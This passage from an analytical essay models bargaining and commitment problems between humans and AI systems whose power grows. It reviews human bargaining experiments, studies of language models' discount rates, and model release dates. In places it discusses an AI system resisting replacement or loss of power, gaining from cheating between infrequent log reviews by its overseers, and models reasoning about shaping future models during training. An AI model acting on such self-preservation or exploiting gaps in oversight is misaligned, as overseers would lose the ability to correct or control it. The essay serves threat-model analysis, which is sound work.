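| Rules on honesty and record-keeping | Fix | A model can't easily check what it is told |
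| Limits on growth in power, and minimum later shares | Fix early | The declining side's bargaining position gets worse with time |

A fixed promise about the distant future may turn out to be harmful or impossible to carry out. Redwood Research's foundation partly avoids this by fixing the donation and the trustees' duty but leaving open how the money is spent, as long as it does no harm. DiGiovanni suggests keeping basic commitments separate from the rules for renegotiating them. Those rules could allow changes only when both sides agree, whereas in the bargaining models either side can reopen the terms at the end of a period. Requiring consent would still give an AI little protection if the developer could keep asking new copies of it until one agreed.

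## Laboratory experiments with people

Historical cases are a poor test of these models because we can rarely tell how much leaders valued the future. In a laboratory, researchers can set how much the future is worth to participants and assign them to conditions at random. *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (Reed, Clark and colleagues, 2016) used random assignment to estimate how a commitment problem affects people's bargaining choices. Other experimenters have varied the chance of another round, the size of the shift in power or the time between decisions.

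### A longer future when power shifts

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play Fearon's model for money. In each round, a pair divided one point, worth a dollar. The rising player proposed a division, and the declining player accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost each player 0.2 points and started a lottery, whose winner took everything in that round and all later ones. The rising player's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in later rounds.

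After each round, the computer continued the game with probability 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the other half. This probability plays the role of the discount factor, δ. At 0.7, Fearon's condition for an attack holds easily (0.19 against 0.018), so the declining player should reject any first offer. At 0.3, the condition fails, and the players should settle on about 0.73 for the declining player.

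Each student played 11 partners and then played all 11 again. In the first pass, the two groups rejected first-round offers about equally often (54% with the longer expected future and 55% with the shorter one). In the second pass, the rates were 63% and 51%. That difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.08, one-sided). The second-pass difference is much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, which players rejected 61% of the time with the longer future and 35% with the shorter one. These generous offers already showed a gap in the first pass (43% against 24%). Tingley also cites a working paper by McBride and Skaperdas that reached a similar conclusion with a different model.

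The theory predicted the overall level of conflict less well. With the shorter future it predicts no rejections, but students rejected half of the first offers, partly because the offers were too low. They averaged 0.63 even the second time through.

In Tingley's experiment, the winner of an earlier lottery also stopped earning when the computer ended the game. The risk of ending therefore had the same effect as pure impatience, unlike a risk of replacement that a model could escape by winning. Tingley's result is thus no reason to think that a model facing early retirement is less likely to resist.

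### A gradual response instead of a threshold

Abbink, Dong and Huang (*Preventive Wars*, 2022) kept the length of the game fixed and varied almost everything else. Their participants, 470 students in Nanjing, played a two-stage game 20 times. In each stage the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. A fight at either stage cancelled any earlier division, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second.

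Fighting immediately is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to add more in the second, when a fight is worth only 1 token to the declining player. In theory, the declining player should therefore always fight immediately. The table shows how often declining players did so in the baseline game and in six variations.

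| Version | Prediction | Fought in the first stage | Fought after being offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift (declining player starts at 70%) | Peace | 41% | 25% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44% | Not comparable |
| Two minutes of free chat before each game | War | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner and roles in all 20 games | War | 37% | 33% |
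| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 27% | 8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 72% | 65% |

In theory, conflict should jump from never to always once an immediate fight is worth more than 10 tokens. Among these students it rose gradually, from 27% of the time when an immediate fight was worth 7 tokens to 41% at 9, 57% at 11 and 72% at 15. If people respond to real shifts in power the same way, keeping a shift just below the theoretical threshold would make conflict somewhat less likely but would not prevent it.

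The version with small losses from fighting is close to the running example. The declining side again starts with a 0.8 chance of winning, and each side loses 5% of what is at stake if they fight. Nearly three quarters of declining players fought, and offering them everything available in the first stage made little difference.

Binding offers helped less than the theory suggests because many were too low. A declining player who could expect 11 tokens from fighting needed a total offer of at least 11, but 42% of the rising players' offers were below that. Players fought after 60% of the low offers and 32% of the adequate ones. The rising players also gained nothing on average from being able to commit, since some offered more than they needed to. A commitment device for AI would have the same limitation, because it would make offers believable without ensuring that they are large enough.

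Free conversation reduced conflict more than binding offers did, even though nothing the players said was enforceable. Pairs who chatted tended to settle on one of two equal divisions, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. In every version without binding offers, the rising player announced a planned second offer, but Abbink and colleagues found no sign that these announcements affected the decision to fight.

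Playing with the same partner also reduced conflict in the Nanjing game, because the declining player was back at 80% at the start of each new game and could punish a partner who had been stingy in the last one. This is compatible with Tingley's result. The shift in power in Tingley's game was permanent, so a longer future meant more rounds in the weaker position. Humans who lose their advantage over AI systems probably can't count on getting it back.

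### Shorter periods when power is stable

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, varied the length of a period directly. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. Each student earned 10 points if both cooperated throughout, and earned nothing while cooperating with a partner who cheated. The payoffs for cheating a cooperator and for mutual cheating differed from match to match.

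In one condition, players could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment and saw each other's switches immediately. In another, the computer divided the minute into eight periods and showed players their partner's choice only at the end of each period. In a third, the whole minute was a single period. The total at stake was the same in all three. The table shows the median share of time that both players cooperated, once they had some experience.

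| Payoff for cheating a cooperator | Payoff if both cheat | Continuous | Eight periods | One period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In further sessions, the same players faced from 2 to 60 periods a minute. Cooperation never developed at two or four periods a minute, but it rose steadily as the periods became shorter. With one-second periods, it was close to the level in continuous time.

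As in the earlier example of the two traders, a cheater profits only until the partner responds. In the continuous games, the typical response took about 0.6 seconds. Let τ be the response time as a fraction of the match, x the payoff for cheating a cooperator and y the payoff when both cheat. A player who simply cooperates until the partner cheats can lose at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best possible timing. In the game with payoffs of 18 and 4, this is 1.5 points with eight periods but only 0.2 points with 60. Friedman and Oprea assume that players will tolerate small losses of this kind, and they derive a predicted median rate of cooperation of

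1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y).

For the same game, the formula gives 93% with one-second periods, 47% with eight periods and zero with four or fewer. The observed rates were close to these figures.

Overcoming Bias' *Continuous Cooperation* concludes from the experiment that it is hard to make people care more about the future, but often easy to make them interact more frequently. More frequent interaction is a good remedy when the gain from cheating builds up over time. In this experiment, cheating a cooperator earned at most 8 extra points over a full minute, or about 0.13 points in a one-second period. If a single act of cheating had won a fixed 8 points, however quickly the partner responded, shorter periods would not have made it less tempting. Seizing lasting control of a system or a territory is closer to this fixed gain.

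The players also saw each other's choices perfectly, so the experiment did not test the problem that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce identified, where short periods contain too little evidence to tell an honest partner from a cheat.

### Fixed and random endings

Under standard theory, cooperation should unravel backward from the known end of a 60-second match. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous games, it usually lasted until the final few seconds. In the main comparison in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015), 192 people played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could switch actions about six times a second. Matches lasted either exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or a random time with the same average.

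| Length of match | Median cooperation, fixed ending | Median cooperation, random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 47% |

Random endings did not increase cooperation in the long matches and reduced it considerably in the short ones. By contrast, earlier experiments with separate rounds had found that people cooperate more when they don't know which round is the last. People who play a fixed number of rounds usually learn with experience to cheat earlier, but these players learned to cheat later. In the 60-second matches, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end at first and about 7 seconds before it in the last few matches.

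Bigoni and colleagues attribute the poor result for short random matches to slow learning. Some of these matches ended almost at once, before a victim could respond, so cheating often seemed profitable. With more experience, players in every condition moved toward cooperation, but those in the short random matches moved most slowly. In an additional treatment, 48 other people played matches of the same varying lengths but knew each length in advance. The comparison suggested that uncertainty about length slowed learning more than the variation in length did.

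People often keep cooperating until shortly before a known end, at least when cheating in the last moments gains them little. This somewhat weakens the earlier argument that a deal with a known last month will fail because the developer has no reason to pay the final installment. The experiments also suggest that an unpredictable retirement date could make cooperation harder to learn, even if the average time in service is the same.

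### Fast talks and slow payments

In most bargaining models, rejecting an offer both prolongs the talks (bargaining delay) and postpones the payment (payment delay). Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, separated the two. All their talks took place within one session, so bargaining delay was negligible, but each rejection postponed a player's payment by a week or a month, depending on the player's randomly assigned group. Each player knew both players' payment delays. They took turns making offers, and each rejection had a 25% chance of ending the game.

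Players whose payment was delayed by a week after each rejected offer got better terms than partners whose payment was delayed by a month, as theory predicts for the more patient side. The advantage was less than 3.5% of the sum to be divided, and about half of all opening offers were equal splits. The advantage was no longer significant when every payment came a week later. In another pairing, each rejection delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player would have to wait a week even if they agreed immediately. That player did better, apparently because the partner was eager for money that was available right away. A special preference for immediate payment can explain this, but discounting at a fixed yearly rate can't.

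Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect to the appeal of equal splits. The risk of the game ending probably also contributed, because a one-in-four chance of losing everything matters far more to both players than a few weeks' wait. If both players discount steadily at 5% a year and don't care about fairness, the standard formula for alternating offers gives a player who loses a week per rejection an opening share only about half a percentage point larger than that of a player who loses a month. Even at 50% a year, the difference is only about five points.

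The distinction matters for fast AI negotiators because the two delays could differ enormously. Two systems might exchange a thousand offers in a second, but the balance of power hardly changes in that time and no payment is likely to arrive any later. All thousand offers therefore belong to a single period for the one-period condition. A modeller who treated each offer as a period with a discount factor of 0.95 would be assuming that a payment loses practically all its value within that second.

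Patience gives a party bargaining power again if rejecting an offer delays the payment. Suppose a company's board releases funds once a month, and the parties have to agree before it meets. If they miss the meeting, the payment comes a month later, however quickly the system can think or talk. A system that discounts at 50% a year loses about 4% of the payment's value from that delay, while one that discounts at 5% a year loses only about 0.4%.

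### Varying both at once

None of these experiments varies the length of a period and the shift in power together. Tingley comes closest, because a higher discount factor can represent shorter periods as well as more patient players. At a constant discount rate, raising δ from 0.3 to 0.7 is equivalent to making periods about 3.4 times shorter. A one-off cost of conflict then equals the benefits from 3.4 times as many periods, but Fearon's condition still holds (0.19 against 0.06). On this interpretation, more frequent meetings made conflict over a sudden jump in power somewhat more likely. But the students knew only the chance of another round, so this is at best indirect evidence.

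A modified version of the Nanjing game could test the question directly. In the version with the smaller shift, an immediate fight is worth 9 tokens to the declining player and the rising player can offer 10, so theory predicts peace. An experimenter could divide the same 20 tokens into four stages of 5 and let the declining player's chance of winning fall evenly from 70% to 30%. Each drop would then be about 13 percentage points, instead of one drop of 40.

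Theory still predicts war in this version. In the first stage, the rising player can offer only 5 tokens. By the second stage, a fight is worth about 6.3 tokens to the declining player, so the rising player will raise the total only to that amount, which is less than the 9 tokens an immediate fight is worth. Shorter stages lead to war because the rising player can hand over less before the other side's threat weakens. If people fought less in the four-stage game anyway, it would be because the smaller steps reassured them in a way that these models leave out.

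### What student subjects can show about AI

On the class reading, humans are the declining side, so experiments with people are relevant. They show that some people will pay to fight now when they expect to be weaker later, even in an abstract game with no history of hatred and no hidden information. The percentages are unlikely to hold outside the laboratory. In Nanjing a baseline fight cost each player about 15 US cents, and Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that this is nothing like the prospect of a major war. Conflict fell sharply when fighting destroyed more of the prize, so people might be far more careful when they had more to lose.

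The role of experience is more worrying. In Tingley's experiment, the length of the future made almost no difference to the overall rejection rate until the students had played 11 games, though it already affected how they responded to generous offers. Governments may face a large shift in power toward AI only once, so they would have to decide without practice. In that case, beginners' behavior is the better guide, and beginners overall fought about half the time whether or not the theory predicted fighting.

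On the single-model reading, the declining side is an AI system, so results from people are much weaker evidence. Students were drawn to equal splits and rejected profitable offers that fell short of them. For instance, when fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but only an offer of all 10 reliably prevented fighting. An AI system may not share this sense of fairness, or may have learned a version of it from human writing.

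Reaction times also differ between people and AI systems, but the formula that fits Friedman and Oprea's results assumes that both sides respond equally quickly. When a person and an AI system interact, how long one side can gain from cheating depends on how quickly the other notices and responds. If a system acts in milliseconds but its overseers read its logs once a week, it has a week to gain from cheating, so its own speed does not make it more cooperative.

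## Experiments on language models' time preferences

On the single-model reading, the deal in the running example fails if the AI system discounts the future at less than about 40% a year. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure language models' discount rates, mostly with questions that economists and psychologists designed for people.

### From choices to a discount rate

The standard question offers a smaller amount sooner or a larger amount later, such as $100 today or $110 in a year. The researcher varies the later amount to find the point at which the model switches. If it switches at $110, a dollar a year away is worth about 91 cents to it, and its discount rate is

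ρ = ln(later amount ÷ sooner amount) ÷ delay in years,

or about 9.5% a year.

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, and some favor whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore repeat each question, swap the order of the options and fit a curve to the answers. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) jointly fitted a yearly discount rate and a noise term that captures how weakly the choices respond to differences in value.

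The formula above takes the same proportion off a payment's value for every year of delay. People tend to discount hyperbolically instead, so that the first weeks of waiting cost them far more than the same number of weeks a year later. The usual hyperbolic formula is

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay and V is what the payment is worth now. The size of k depends on the unit of time. A k of 0.01 per day and a k of 3.65 per year describe the same person.

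### Steep discounting in 2023 and 2024

Goli and Singh asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger amount up to three years after that. The larger amounts corresponded to interest rates from 5% to 200% a year, and the questions were in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait at 200% than at 5%, so no discount rate describes its choices. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, but its fitted discount rates were roughly 170% to 220% a year, or 120% to 147% if it reasoned step by step first. With questions in English and amounts in dollars, its fitted rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in similar studies of people.

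These rates compound once a year, whereas ρ compounds continuously. At 119%, a dollar received in a year is worth 46 cents today, so ρ is about 78%. Rates of 170% to 220% give a ρ of about 100% to 117%. Taken literally, they imply a party so impatient that the running example's deal would work even on poor terms.

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) first tested whether models preferred some money to none and valued a payment less the longer they had to wait for it. Three of nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All three discounted more steeply than the human subjects of an earlier study, over delays of one month to 50 years.

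### Lower rates in newer models

Later models, asked a different question, gave different results. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in a month, six months, a year or five years. They then found the interest rate that best matched each model's choices and gave the model a reliability score. The score is 1 if the model always switches between the two options exactly where that rate predicts, and is lower the more its choices depart from that prediction. The table shows seven of the models.

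| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
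| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |

All 16 models had overall rates between 3.8% and 11.4%. When the prompt stated an interest rate and asked for choices consistent with it, 15 of the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so their choices don't seem to result from arithmetic errors. The sixteenth model was no longer available for this test. Newer models also tended to be more reliable.

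All of these rates are well below 40%, including the 24.8% that Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed over one month. If these were the models' own discount rates, the deal in the running example would fail for every model. It is hard to say how much of the change since 2023 comes from the models, because the questions changed too. GPT-4 answered as a survey participant, while the newer models answered on behalf of a user.

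Many of the models seem least patient over one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be allowing for the trouble of waiting, and a simple calculation supports this. If GPT-4o discounted at a constant 5.5% and also treated any wait as a fixed nuisance worth 60 cents, its measured rates would be about 12.7%, 6.7%, 6.1% and 5.6%, which are close to the actual figures. The 60 cents greatly raises the one-month rate on $100 but barely affects the rate over several years.

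### Converting a fitted rate

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four language models a 27-question test that psychologists had developed to compare heroin users with other people. The models were two small open ones, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and a Claude and a Gemini model. Their fitted values of k were between 0.0016 and 0.0041, three to eight times lower than the human control group's 0.013.

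Their formula doesn't name a unit for the delay, but the questions state delays in days. One asks about $31 today or $85 in 7 days, for instance. The values of k are therefore per day. A reader who took Qwen3-4B's 0.0025 as a yearly figure would conclude that it barely discounts at all. Over 365 days, the formula gives

1/(1 + 0.0025 × 365) ≈ 0.52.

A dollar received in a year is worth 52 cents today, equivalent to a constant discount rate of about 65% a year. The model is patient by the standard of this test, but its discount rate is well above the 40% threshold.

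With hyperbolic discounting, however, the equivalent constant rate falls as the delay grows. The table shows this decline for the values of k that the test produced with an ordinary adult persona.

| Who answered | k per day | Over one month | Over one year | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 57% | 46% | 39% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 88% | 65% | 52% | 23% |
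| People (control group) | 0.013 | 400% | 175% | 118% | 39% |

The questions cover delays of days and months, so the figures for two and ten years assume that the same curve continues.

Two modellers who start from the same answers to the same questions can disagree about whether a deal is possible because they chose different period lengths. Suppose k is 0.0016. If one modeller treats the running example's two years as a single period, the discount factor, δ, is 0.461, which is just above the 0.4545 threshold, so bargaining must fail. If the other uses monthly periods, calculates a δ of 0.954 for the first month and applies it 24 times, the discount factor over two years is 0.32, and the deal becomes possible.

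Neither calculation is quite right, because a hyperbolic discounter doesn't apply one factor to every period. In the most generous deal, the declining side gains 0.25 of the flow for two years, compared with fighting, and then loses 0.30 of it for as long as the benefits last. Under the hyperbolic formula, a flow that lasts L years is worth ln(1 + kL)/k, with k per year, and this grows without limit as L increases. Fighting is the better choice if

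ln(1 + kL) > 1.83 × ln(1 + 2k).

This holds for Qwen3-4B if the benefits last more than about 6.3 years, and at the human rate if they last more than about 15.5 years. An agent with a constant discount rate of 65% would accept the deal however long the benefits lasted. Hyperbolic discounters can therefore be impatient about next month and still give the distant future enough weight to reject a deal that leaves them permanently worse off.

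Hyperbolic discounting also makes a party reverse its choice as a date approaches. With a k of 0.0025, $105 in 13 months is worth slightly more today than $100 in 12 months, so the model would wait for the larger sum. When the first date arrives, the $105 is still a month away and worth only about $98, so the model would choose the $100. A monthly review lets such a party undo its earlier choice.

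A second test in the same paper supports the idea that rates fall with delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, GPT-5.4 waited for $100,000 62.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 81% of the time. Both always waited for $300,000. A party that discounts at a constant rate and always waits for the $300,000 must have a rate below about 29% a year. A hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.0016 predicts a similar pattern, because under it the $20,000, $100,000 and $300,000 payments are worth about $15,500, $14,600 and $43,900 today.

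### How stable the measurements are

The finding that models are more patient than people depends on the scoring method, which can make Qwen3-4B look either far more patient than people or less patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later payment in each of the 27 questions to find the exact amount at which a model switched, stopping at 20 times the immediate payment. By this method, Qwen3-4B's average k was 0.076, almost six times the human figure, and its median was 0.018. The human figure comes from the original questionnaire, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

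Asking for an explanation made Qwen3-4B more impatient. It had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions when it answered directly, but on only 10 when it reasoned first. It once chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available immediately. Some explanations contradicted the answers. With a heroin-user persona, the model's explanation favored taking $14 today, but it then chose the later payment.

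A model should be more likely to choose the later payment when the premium for waiting is higher or the wait is shorter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the fitted choices of most models it studied, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern consistently.

Larger models seem more stable in some respects. Fish and colleagues tested six models with 36 different users' names in the prompt, and the choice of model still explained 97.9% of the variation in fitted rates. Changing the name is a mild test, though. In the investment questions, the order of the options largely determined Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer. The model chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first. Averaging the two figures would hide this effect and suggest a moderate preference for waiting.

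Researchers can also change these preferences through prompts. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared models' choices under prompts that stressed either the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented. The two models adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were supposed to represent.

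Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the internal processing of a version of Qwen3-4B instead of its prompt, a technique called steering. They recorded the model's internal activity for 300 pairs of short-term and long-term choices and took the average difference between the two. Adding this difference back while the model ran made long-term answers more likely, and subtracting it made short-term answers more likely. At the best setting, the relative odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold on 20 new questions. Stronger steering made the model's writing worse. The experiment used only one small model, and the effect of steering on a party's willingness to keep a deal is unknown.

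If steering worked on more capable systems, one party's discount rate would no longer be fixed. On the single-model reading, the developer could try to make the declining side, the AI system, less patient. This would weaken the system's motive to resist a gradual loss of power, but it would also make the system care less about later payments. A system that expected this change might also see it as a further loss and have more reason to act first.

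### Advice, imitation or the model's own stakes

A choice about money shows how a party values time only if the money matters to that party, and Fish and colleagues' models were choosing for someone else. A good adviser would compare the offer with what the user could earn on savings or would pay on a loan, so a discount rate near 5% may simply reflect ordinary interest rates. This kind of measurement still has some bearing on the class reading, because if governments ask AI systems whether to accept a smaller share later or call a halt now, the systems' patience as advisers could influence what the human side does.

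In the other studies, the models come closer to imitating people. Qwen3-4B answered as a 35-year-old with a stable job, so its k is a guess about how such a person would behave. Goli and Singh told GPT to assume it was a survey participant. GPT sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so they wrote a reply in which it agreed to take part, and inserted that reply into the conversation before each question.

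Even a model that cared about the money might refuse to wait because it doubted the promise. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, citing, among other reasons, the chance that the payer would default. Goli and Singh likewise found that GPT-4 wrote more about risk and uncertainty as the delay grew. A fitted discount rate therefore reflects both impatience and distrust, so a more credible promise could lower it without making the model more patient.

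*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closest to asking about outcomes that could matter to a model itself. It infers a model's preferences from many choices between possible outcomes. To test time preference, it gave GPT-4o choices between rewards at different delays. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers closely, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper treats this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. That is partly right, since a hyperbolic curve falls slowly at long delays, but a party with hyperbolic discounting can still be impatient. The human control group's curve is also hyperbolic, and it puts the value of a dollar a year away at 17 cents.

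According to Fish and colleagues, this test also used money. Elsewhere, the paper tests outcomes that concern the models more directly. Models had a moderate tendency to prefer outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves were copied. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The paper notes that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. If the aversion reflects anything the models would act on, it is relevant to how much they would lose by being replaced. However, neither test varied how far in the future the outcome was.

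An experimenter could combine the two approaches by offering a model a choice between a $100 donation today to a charity it has named and a larger one later, for example in a year. The experimenter would make the payments and would need to convince the model that they were real. Some of the later dates could fall before the model's announced retirement and others after it. If its willingness to wait dropped suddenly at the retirement date, that would suggest that it cares mainly about what happens while it is in service. A smooth decline would suggest ordinary discounting.

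### Caring beyond the current episode

Such a drop would be an extreme case of the distinction between episode-bound and longer-term goals. An episode is a stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as one conversation or one coding task. A system's goals are episode-bound if they concern only results within the current episode, and longer-term if they also concern what happens in later episodes or after the system is replaced.

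A discount rate describes this difference badly. An episode-bound system might be perfectly patient within a week-long task but give no weight to anything after it, which means a discount factor of 1 until the episode ends and 0 from then on. Such a system would have no reason to resist now to prevent a decline in its power over the next two years, and a promise of payment in five years would be worthless to it. It could still misbehave to get a better score today.

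On the single-model reading, the commitment problem therefore requires goals that outlast the episode. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its actions in training will shape future models. Such a model can at least reason about what happens after the current episode, but it is harder to tell whether its goals extend that far. It may pursue certain results in later models for their own sake, or because it interprets protecting future models as part of its present task. A developer might be able to remove the second motive by changing the instructions, but the first would probably survive such a change.

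The investment questions show that instructions can set a model's horizon. When the prompt said that only results within one, two or five years counted, Claude Opus 4.7 always chose the six-month payment and GPT-5.4 almost always did. With a ten-year deadline, both always chose the ten-year payment. About half the time, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose the payment that would arrive too late. For the more capable models, the horizon in a given task may come largely from the prompt, and a test with one deadline is weak evidence of how they behave under another.

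### Repeated games with an uncertain end

In a repeated game, the experimenter controls how much future rounds matter by choosing how likely the game is to end. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example of the two traders. The game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The prompt included this probability and an instruction to maximize total score.

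These probabilities correspond to δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Honesty can be self-enforcing when δ is at least 0.5, which is true in the first two settings but not in the third. The table compares the expected scores from two strategies against a partner who cooperates until cheated and then cheats forever. The scores don't account for the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average number of rounds | Always cooperating | Always cheating |
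|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

Each tournament had five phases, each with 276 matches among 24 players. Most players followed fixed rules, such as copying the opponent's last move. After each phase, more successful strategies gained copies and less successful ones lost them. Across seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions and explained each one.

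The models played differently depending on the probability that the game would end, and their explanations often mentioned how long it was likely to last. Each company's models also had a distinct style. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to the conditions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did much worse for it among hostile opponents, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated the OpenAI player. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, was the quickest to restore cooperation after a breach. All of these models are now old, so current ones may play differently.

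A model can mention the future in its reasoning without weighing it correctly. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cheated in the fourth round on the grounds that the game might soon be over. Its opponent copied Gemini's last move but forgave one breach in ten. Cheating for the rest of the match would have earned Gemini about 5.6 points on average, while returning to steady cooperation would have earned about 9.3. Gemini had no access to its opponent's rule, so the decision may have been reasonable, but a 25% chance of ending was not a good enough reason for it.

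Because the ending probability was the same for every model, differences between the models don't show that one is more patient than another. OpenAI's models may have cooperated by default, or because training had made them agreeable. The tournaments test whether models respond to a stated ending probability. Each main combination of models and ending probability ran only once.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) pairs games that have a 0, 0.5 or 0.75 probability of continuing after each round with games of exactly one, two or four rounds, so that the average lengths match. This design could separate the effect of an uncertain ending from that of a short game.

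Power is stable in all of these games, and no player can end one by winning. To test the commitment problem, an experimenter could have language models play the two-stage game that Abbink and colleagues gave to students in Nanjing, and then the version with four smaller stages. Models can play thousands of games cheaply, so the experimenter could independently vary the number of stages, the size of the power shift and the chance that the game ends. If the prompt told the models to maximize their score, their choices would show how well they understood the game, but not what they would do to avoid being replaced.

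## Records of deployed systems

Developers publish many of the dates on which models are released and retired, information that no experiment can provide. These dates give actual lengths for most of the candidate periods for AI: a model generation, a training run, a deployment window and a day of operation.

### The length of a generation

The table covers each company's strongest generally available model and leaves out cheaper and specialized versions. Most of the Anthropic dates come from the company's *Release notes*, and the last comes from its launch post for Claude Fable 5.2. The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a community-run record of when software loses support.

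| Anthropic | Days since previous | OpenAI | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (Aug 5, 2025) | – | GPT-5 (Aug 7, 2025) | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 29) | 55 | GPT-5.1 (Nov 12) | 97 |
| Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | 56 | GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026) | 73 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5, 2026) | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 (Apr 16) | 70 | GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | 49 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 28) | 42 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9) | 77 |
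| Fable 5 (June 9) | 12 | GPT-6 Astra (Sept 3) | 56 |
| Fable 5.1 (Sept 1) | 84 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | 75 |
| Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | 69 | | |

The average gap is 58 days at Anthropic and 67 days at OpenAI, so a generation lasts about two months. In the running example, the rising side's chance of winning grows by 0.2 a year, or about 0.03 in two months. That increase is a third of the two sides' combined loss from conflict, which is too little to meet the one-period condition. The cumulative condition still holds because it doesn't depend on the length of a period.

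The gaps between releases vary a lot. Fable 5 came out only 12 days after Opus 4.8, so parties that met once a month could have missed the chance to renegotiate between the two.

### Training runs and internal use

Developers publish much less about training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026 on three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Runs therefore finished every month or two, but without the starting dates, outsiders cannot tell how long each one took.

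The July model was still unreleased more than three months later, when METR published its report on November 5. The wait was shorter for Claude Opus 5, which launched on July 24, 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that its training data ran up to May, so the remaining training and testing took at most about 12 weeks.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three internal models were better than any public one. A government that judges the balance of power from public models may therefore be a generation or more behind. If it wants to negotiate before a jump, it must do so before internal use starts.

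### Growth over each interval

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software.

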